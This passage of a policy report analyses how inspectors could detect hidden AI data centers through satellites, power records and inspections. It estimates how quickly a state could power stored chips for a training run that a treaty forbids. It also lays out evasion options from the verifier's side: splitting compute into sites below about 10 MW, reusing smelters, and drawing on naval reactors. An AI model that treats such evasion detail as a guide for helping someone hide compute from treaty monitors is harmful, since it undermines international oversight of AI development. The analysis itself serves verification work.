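Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can mostly detect facilities above about 10 MW if the owner isn't hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Their reasoning starts with cooling, because large cooling towers and water-cooled chiller plants make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A 10 MW AI facility fits into about 2,000 square meters, so a group of cooling towers beside it is unusual for a building that size.

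A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling equipment is like that on millions of ordinary buildings.

The 10 MW figure is based on a single open analysis. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested a program that classifies satellite images as data centers or other buildings. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's true threshold could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

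False alarms are another difficulty. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of 100,000 large buildings, for example, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check. A classifier that recognizes every data center in a test can therefore still be hard to use across a whole country.

The amount of computing the threshold represents also depends on the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The earlier formula, which includes cooling and the network, gives only about 4,900 to 5,700 H100s for 10 MW, but 17,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are Rubin GPUs. A state with new chips could thus run three to four times as much computing on the same power.

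Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, but they haven't studied active concealment closely and call the uncertainty large. So a satellite search that found nothing would be fairly good evidence against an ordinary 200 MW campus, but much weaker evidence against a well-hidden one.

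### Underground, industrial and underwater sites

Data centers in mines or caverns, in ordinary industrial buildings, or on the seabed are harder to find than an open campus. Teague and colleagues think a state trying to evade an agreement is least likely to choose the seabed. Industrial buildings are the easiest to set up, and underground sites are much easier to maintain than underwater ones.

Their study of underwater sites shows that these are much more visible during construction than in operation. Once a site is running, the sea usually spreads its heat too widely for satellites to detect. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers, and the hum of the site's transformers resembles that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations. Construction, however, requires laying power cables. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30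 of them can handle the power cables needed, and these ships normally broadcast their positions.

Maintaining chips under the sea would attract attention later. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A technician on land can often fix the fault by replacing a part or reconnecting a cable, but an undersea operator would need many spare connections or frequent visits by ship.

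An underground site avoids the ships, but its heat still has to come out somewhere, and excavation produces spoil and traffic. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

### Power sources compared by visibility

The ratings in the next table are judgments for a site of about 200 MW.

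| Power source | What satellites could show | Records that would help | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power at a known industrial site | Added cooling equipment | Meter readings, factory output | Low |
| Grid power at a new site | Cleared land, a new line and substation, cooling equipment | Connection request, meter readings | High |
| Onsite gas | Rows of turbines, hot exhaust, a pipeline trench or fuel trucks | Turbine sales and rentals, gas deliveries | High |
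| New small reactor on land | Years of construction, warm cooling water | Nuclear licenses and inspections | High |
| Naval reactor | A vessel that stays in one place, warm water | Few that a navy would share | Uncertain |

Grid power at a working factory or smelter is the hardest source to notice, because the substation is already there and the utility expects a large, steady load. If the chips replaced the factory's machines, its metered electricity use might hardly change, but its output would fall and its buildings would need different cooling. Inspectors could find the mismatch by comparing a smelter's electricity use with its aluminum shipments.

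Onsite gas is quicker to install than most alternatives but leaves the most signs. Permits, lawsuits and residents drew attention to xAI's turbines, and a secret site would have none of these. But turbines for 200 MW take up a lot of open ground, and the companies that sell or rent them would know where they went. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends using suppliers' records to look for hidden data centers, and such records should be at least as useful for generators as for servers.

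Nuclear reactors don't burn anything and need no daily fuel deliveries, so several of the tests for gas power would not detect them. A new reactor on land takes years to build and is hard to mistake for anything else, but naval reactors already exist. Scher and Thiergart estimate their electrical output at tens of megawatts to the low hundreds, with the highest on some aircraft carriers, and count at least 100 of them in the United States. They think a state could secretly assemble hundreds of megawatts from naval reactors, though not easily.

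Powering a fleet of 100,000 H100s, which would draw 174 to 203 MW, would take one of the largest naval reactors or several smaller ones. Only six countries operate nuclear-powered vessels. These reactors are designed to drive ships, so the state would have to bring the power ashore and do without the vessels for months. Rival navies already track each other's carriers and submarines, and would probably notice several missing from service.

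The reactor would warm the surrounding water, but perhaps not enough for satellites to detect. Teague and colleagues mention a study that used satellites to follow warm water up to 100 kilometers from a Korean nuclear plant. That plant produces about 5,900 MW, nearly 30 times as much as the chip site would need. Using naval reactors as a hidden power source is therefore plausible in theory but untested.

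### One large site or many small ones

Splitting the fleet across many sites would make each one harder to see. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, and put the power at about 6 MW per site, which covers only the servers. With cooling and other equipment, each site would draw 8.7 to 10.2 MW, close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to start failing.

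Scher and Thiergart think a state that wants to break an agreement would accept a 30 percent higher cost. If the whole penalty came as slower training, the 146-day run would take 190 days.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If other states have a chance p of finding each site during the run, and the sites are independent, the chance that they find at least one of n sites is

1 − (1 − p)^n

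If each of 20 sites has an independent 5 percent chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found is 64 percent. If a single large site would have a 20 percent chance of being found, 20 small sites would match that only if each had a 1.1 percent chance, which would make each about 18 times harder to find than the large one. Sites of 10 MW might well be that much harder to spot by satellite than a 200 MW campus. They are less likely to be that much harder to find through human sources, since every site needs technicians, guards and deliveries.

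The same suppliers and network engineers may also serve several sites, so one informant could expose them all. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and checks on the custody of chips to work even if a state spreads its AI development over fairly small clusters. But if inspectors found one site and couldn't trace the others, the state would lose only a twentieth of its computing.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines a more extreme split, into clusters that each fall below the 16-H100 limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. A frontier-scale run would take tens of thousands of these clusters, and technicians would have to visit every one. MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that a state could keep this secret, because of whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to a place that another party suspects). MIRI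 gives no probability, and as the research institute behind the treaty, it is defending its own proposal. But its conclusion is more convincing for tens of thousands of sites than for 20, because more people would be involved.

A state that needs a few hundred megawatts might therefore choose a handful of medium-sized sites that already have power, rather than one very large site or many small ones. Each would still be large enough to be worth inspecting.

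### From a large load to proof of a violation

An undeclared load of 50 MW doesn't prove that anybody is training AI. The outside of a building doesn't show with certainty whether it holds an AI cluster or other dense computing, and the owner may have an innocent explanation.

What inspectors need to prove depends on the agreement. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility is a violation, so inspectors would only have to get inside and see the chips. If an agreement allowed large clusters and limited only training runs, inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing.

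Baker and colleagues think measurements such as power draw may distinguish AI development from the everyday running of models. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a capable state is trying to mislead inspectors. Meta already runs filler calculations, for an ordinary engineering reason, that remove some of the power swings that make training recognizable. Power readings are therefore better grounds for demanding an inspection than for deciding what the chips are being used for.

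How soon an inspection happens matters as much as what it finds. A new site gives the longest warning, because cleared land and foundations are visible many months before the first chip runs. The Sentinel-2 satellites pass over most places about every five days. If clouds hide a site on 60 percent of passes, the chance of no clear image in a month is about 5 percent. But building a data center or power plant does not by itself break any rule, and other states might watch the construction for a year without knowing its purpose.

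Other states would get much less warning from an emptied AI hall, since the cooling and substation are already in place. Suppose they notice the heat 30 days after training starts and need another 30 days to get inspectors inside. The full fleet would need only 86 more days to finish, much less than the seven months in Gan's example. If the state had power for only half the fleet, 233 days would remain, or nearly eight months.

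Inspectors who already monitor the declared stockpile should notice its removal within days, before the state has connected any racks and there is power use to detect. They would then start looking for the power source knowing how many chips were taken and roughly how many megawatts they need. If the chips were never declared, their electricity use may be the first warning.

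## Scenario calculations: weeks, months or years

Inspectors who find a declared fleet missing would want to know how soon it could be running again. Builders of large projects estimate such times with the critical path method, which adds up the durations of steps that must be done in sequence and counts only the longest of any steps that can be done at the same time.

### One site from decision to training

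Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s in storage, mobile generators with enough fuel, and a sound but empty factory building. It also has switchgear and cooling equipment in stock, or can take them from other customers.

| Step | Duration | Earliest start | Finished by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and design | 4 weeks | Decision | Week 4 |
| Power: generators, fuel lines and main cables | 15 weeks | Week 4 | Week 19 |
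| Electrical fit-out: switchgear, local transformers and rack supplies | 16 weeks | Week 4 | Week 20 |
| Cooling: chillers, pipes and fans | 20 weeks | Week 4 | Week 24 |
| Racks, chips and network | 17 weeks | Week 4 | Week 21 |
| Tests under load | 4 weeks | Week 24 | Week 28 |

The time for power is what xAI needed to get 17 turbines running at Southaven, and the time for chips is its 122 days at Colossus. The others are estimates for a government that leaves out backup equipment. The total is

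4 + the longest of (15, 16, 20, 17) + 4 = 28 weeks

The same steps would take 76 weeks if done one after another. The completion date depends on cooling. The power work could finish five weeks late without delaying the site, so generators that arrived ten weeks late would delay it by five weeks. Halving the time for cooling would save only three weeks, because installing the chips would then take longest.

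If crews finish the building one hall at a time, the first tenth of the fleet could perhaps start training after about 14 weeks. But 28 weeks for the whole fleet is optimistic. If each of the four parallel jobs has an independent 80 percent chance of finishing by week 24, the chance that all four finish by then is 41 percent.

### Three fleets and four starting points

The next table gives the time from the decision until the whole fleet can train. It assumes a large industrial country whose government puts the project first and accepts lower reliability than a commercial customer would. Including cooling, the three fleets need about 17–20 MW, 174–203 MW and 1.7–2.0 GW. Each cell also names the step that determines the time, and an asterisk marks times based mainly on judgment.

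| Starting point | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied AI halls, still energized | 1–3 months: installing and testing chips | 2–5 months: installing and testing chips | 4–9 months: finding enough crews* |
| Powered mine or industrial site | 3–7 months: cooling | 6–15 months: building and cooling | 12–24 months: cooling equipment and crews* |
| Generators in hand, with an empty building | 3–7 months: cooling* | 6–12 months: cooling and electrical fit-out | 14–28 months: halls and a gas pipeline* |
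| Nothing prepared | 4–10 months: switchgear and cooling* | 12–30 months: transformers or generators | 24–50 months: power supply and halls |

The best precedent for emptied halls is the Austin site where Core Scientific delivered 16 MW, enough for about 11,000 H100s, in at most about three months. Reinstalling 100,000 H100s in two months would require moving about 80 racks of 32 GPUs a day, then testing for three weeks. At xAI's slower pace, it would take five months. Some of China's idle data centers may be halls of this kind. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang calling them "completely empty, fully powered", though he wants to sell chips there and so has a reason to stress China's strengths.

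The figures for mines are the times that commercial conversions take, minus the time a state in a hurry could save. A million H100s would fill about 21 average American mines.

The range for the largest fleet with generators already in hand is based on the growth of Colossus 2, which gained about 50 MW of IT power a month. At that rate, one site would take 28 months to reach the 1,450 MW needed, and two sites would take 14. Abilene grew by about 28 MW a month from bare ground. At that rate, one site would take 51 months and two would take 26.

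### Adding the training run

The length of the forbidden run depends on the agreement's cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which specify a cap. One sets it at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s would pass those limits in 7 hours, 3 days and 293 days, respectively. With 10,000 H100s, the times are 3 days, 29 days and 8 years. Under the two lower caps, a small fleet in an emptied hall is therefore a serious breakout risk, and nearly all the delay comes from preparation.

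A very large fleet can finish a run before most of it has power. The example run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes a million H100s only 14.6 days. If chips come into use at a steady rate, the run ends after

√(2 × run time on the full fleet × time to power the full fleet)

If powering all the chips takes 180 days, the run ends on day 73, with only 40 percent of the fleet in use. Days are counted from when the first chips start, and the calculation assumes that the work can be spread across several campuses without loss. Still, a state with a million chips might finish the run in about three months even if powering its whole fleet took more than six.

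### 100,000 chips and only 60 MW

Suppose 100,000 H100s are installed in finished halls, but the site has only 60 MW. It gains 20 MW every 30 days until it reaches the 174 MW the fleet needs. The example run takes 146 days at full power, so it needs 174 × 146, or about 25,400, megawatt-days.

| Days | Facility power | H100s running | Share of the run finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 60 MW | 34,000 | 7% |
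| 31–60 | 80 MW | 46,000 | 17% |
| 61–90 | 100 MW | 57,000 | 28% |
| 91–120 | 120 MW | 69,000 | 43% |
| 121–150 | 140 MW | 80,000 | 59% |
| 151–180 | 160 MW | 92,000 | 78% |
| 181–212 | 174 MW | 100,000 | 100% |

The run ends on about day 212. If the state waited for full power, the run would start on day 180 and finish on day 326. If the supply stayed at 60 MW, the run would take 423 days.

Starting at once wins because all the early work counts, provided that engineers can add chips during the run. If they have to fix the size of the cluster at the start, waiting can pay. The finishing day is then

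t + W ÷ P

where t is the day the run starts, W is the 25,400 megawatt-days of work and P is the power available on day t. A state that started at once would finish on day 423. If it waited 60 days, it would finish on day 314, and if it waited 120, on day 301. A wait of 180 days is too long and moves the finish back to day 326.

When the supply grows by a steady g megawatts a day, the best time to start is when

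P = √(W × g)

Here the threshold is 130 MW, which the site reaches after about three and a half months. If the site gained only 5 MW a month, the threshold would be 65 MW, and the state should start almost immediately.

A state that fears discovery has another reason to wait for full power, because the run would then give off heat for 146 days instead of 212. But waiting would delay the finish by nearly four months, and other states might notice the construction anyway.

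### Which assumptions matter most

The type of chip can matter more than the growth of the power supply. The next table uses the same site, with the same 60 MW and monthly additions, and a fleet equivalent to 100,000 H100s. It assumes that every chip type reaches the same share of its peak 8-bit rate.

| Stored chips | Power for the full fleet | Run ends |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 353 MW | Day 325 |
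| Huawei Ascend 910C | 230–263 MW | Day 250–270 |
| H100 | 174 MW | Day 212 |
| GB200 | 91 MW | Day 160 |
| Rubin | 49 MW | Day 146 |

With Rubin GPUs, 60 MW is enough to power the whole fleet on the first day, but an A100 fleet would not reach full power before the run ended.

Preparation before the breach makes the largest difference. A state that has already bought generators, switchgear and chillers needs 6–12 months to bring 100,000 H100s into use, instead of 12–30. If it has also built and energized suitable halls, perhaps for ordinary cloud computing, it needs only 2–5 months.

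The estimates already assume that the state gives up commercial reliability. If it kept the backup equipment and the full tests, 100,000 H100s at a mine would take 9 to 20 months instead of 6 to 15.

Ordering industry to stop saves time only at sites delayed by a lack of electricity. In the 28-week example, it would save no time, because cooling takes longer than power. At the site with 60 MW, closing a smelter on the same substation could supply the missing 114 MW at once, and the run would finish on day 146 instead of day 212. A state with nothing prepared would save even more time by putting its chips at the smelter, because it would no longer have to build a substation. Its wait would fall from 12–30 months to about 6–15 months.

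### How long a delay would be enough

A proposal published in September 2026 calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years, so that at least one year remains if the estimate proves wrong. That is the time needed to reach dangerous capabilities, such as AI that improves itself without human help, which might take several training runs and new research. The times calculated in this section cover only one training run.

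For 100,000 H100s and the 146-day run, the totals are:

- 7 to 10 months from emptied AI halls
- 11 to 20 months from a powered mine or industrial site
- 11 to 17 months with generators in hand
- 17 to 35 months with nothing prepared

Only a state with nothing prepared could take two years to bring its stored chips into use, and it might take less. A state with emptied data halls would finish in under a year. An agreement that aimed for a delay of two or three years could not rely on a shortage of electricity.

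Epoch AI puts the time to build a very large data center, with perhaps a million GPUs, at one to three years in its discussion and two to three in its summary table. This report's estimate for a million H100s, starting with nothing prepared, is longer, at 24 to 50 months. Epoch AI chose figures near the low end because builders can work on several parts of a large site at once. It also cites Meta's Hyperion cluster of more than 1.5 GW, which should take four to five years.

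Epoch AI also estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time a project takes. In these scenarios, going from 100,000 to a million H100s adds 12 to 20 months when nothing is prepared, but only 2 to 4 months when the halls are ready. Most of the extra time is for construction, which the owner of emptied halls has already finished.

The longest published estimate comes from Scher and colleagues, who think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if an agreement had eliminated both existing chips and the factories that make them. If the chips were kept but their power supply was removed, most of that delay would disappear.

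In Gan's model, the response window is the time the violator needs to catch up minus the time the other country needs to restart its own work. If both countries hold similar fleets and need the same time to power them, the two preparation times cancel. The window is then roughly the length of the training run, minus the time the violation goes unnoticed. Removing the power equipment on both sides would therefore give diplomacy, sanctions or sabotage more time to work, but would not help a country that planned to respond by restarting its own chips.

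### What draft agreements say about power

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has almost no rules for the sites where stored chips could be switched on. It defines AI hardware to include power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips and networks, and its power-off rule applies to all of that hardware. If a party broke the agreement, the executive council could also require it to give up AI hardware, which could include its cooling equipment. But the definition probably covers only equipment in and around the racks. None of the fifteen articles limits substations, generators or the halls from which chips have been removed.

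Under the draft agreement, most chips would stay where they are. Large data centers would become monitored facilities, and mainly clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move. A hall for 1,000 H100s draws about 2 MW, so most of the abandoned halls would be small, although a large site that inspectors couldn't secure would also lose its chips. Scher and colleagues add that the receiving facilities might need more capacity, so the agreement could lead owners to build more energized halls.

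A large fleet switched off in its racks could be brought into use sooner than any fleet in the table of starting points, because nobody has to install it. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, since an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point. But an operator who takes back control of the site can restore power just as easily. The other parties would then depend on inspectors to notice and on their own ability to disable the chips.

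Scher and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards for parties that worry about withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or parties could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries. If the chips were stored abroad, a state would have to recover them before it could power them at home.

The draft does use power monitoring to find chips. Scher and colleagues rate it as very useful for finding another country's clusters of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, but don't list it as a method for finding smaller ones. They suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a secret data center.

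### Counting or removing energized capacity

An agreement could require each party to declare its sites with more than, say, 10 MW of energized capacity, along with their meter readings and the equipment they power. This would show inspectors where a fleet could start within weeks. It would also reveal new power capacity, which a chip count would not. A state could build 500 MW of ordinary cloud data centers during the agreement and shorten its breakout by a year or more without acquiring any AI chips. Gan makes a similar point about computing in general, that during a pause both countries obey, the capacity for a breakout can grow while the visible gap between them stays the same.

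Counting would cost industry little because utilities already meter large customers. Scher and colleagues also consider electricity data easier to share than most intelligence. Checking the declarations would take more work. Scher and colleagues' draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so visiting each of the 137 American cryptocurrency mines once would take nearly seven years. Inspectors would need to make routine visits or read meters remotely.

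Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, because chips are closer to the activity an agreement regulates and come from a narrow supply chain. A register of energized capacity would make more sense as an addition to chip tracking than as a replacement.

Removing equipment could slow a breakout, while counting capacity only gives earlier warning of one. For 100,000 H100s, inspectors could verify the removal of three or four large transformers more easily than they could track 12,500 servers. But the state could move its chips to a mine or smelter instead, so removing the transformers from every emptied AI hall would add only about 4 to 10 months. A longer delay would require the agreement to cover those sites as well.

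Keeping 1 GW of data center halls out of use for a year would cost over $5 billion, based on the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimate of what delays cost data centers. The actual loss from emptied AI halls would be smaller, because much of that sum is income from AI chips that the agreement has already shut down. A limit on energized capacity at factories and smelters would be harder to justify, since it would stop ordinary production to remove one of many places where the chips could go.

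Rules on cooling would do less harm to other industries, because few users besides AI data centers need equipment that can carry 130 kilowatts of heat away from a single rack. Cooling also often takes longer to install than power. An agreement could require owners to remove the liquid-cooling equipment from emptied halls and to declare new purchases. That would delay the use of stored GB200, GB300 or Rubin racks, but H100s and eight-GPU B300 servers can use air cooling, which an agreement could hardly restrict.
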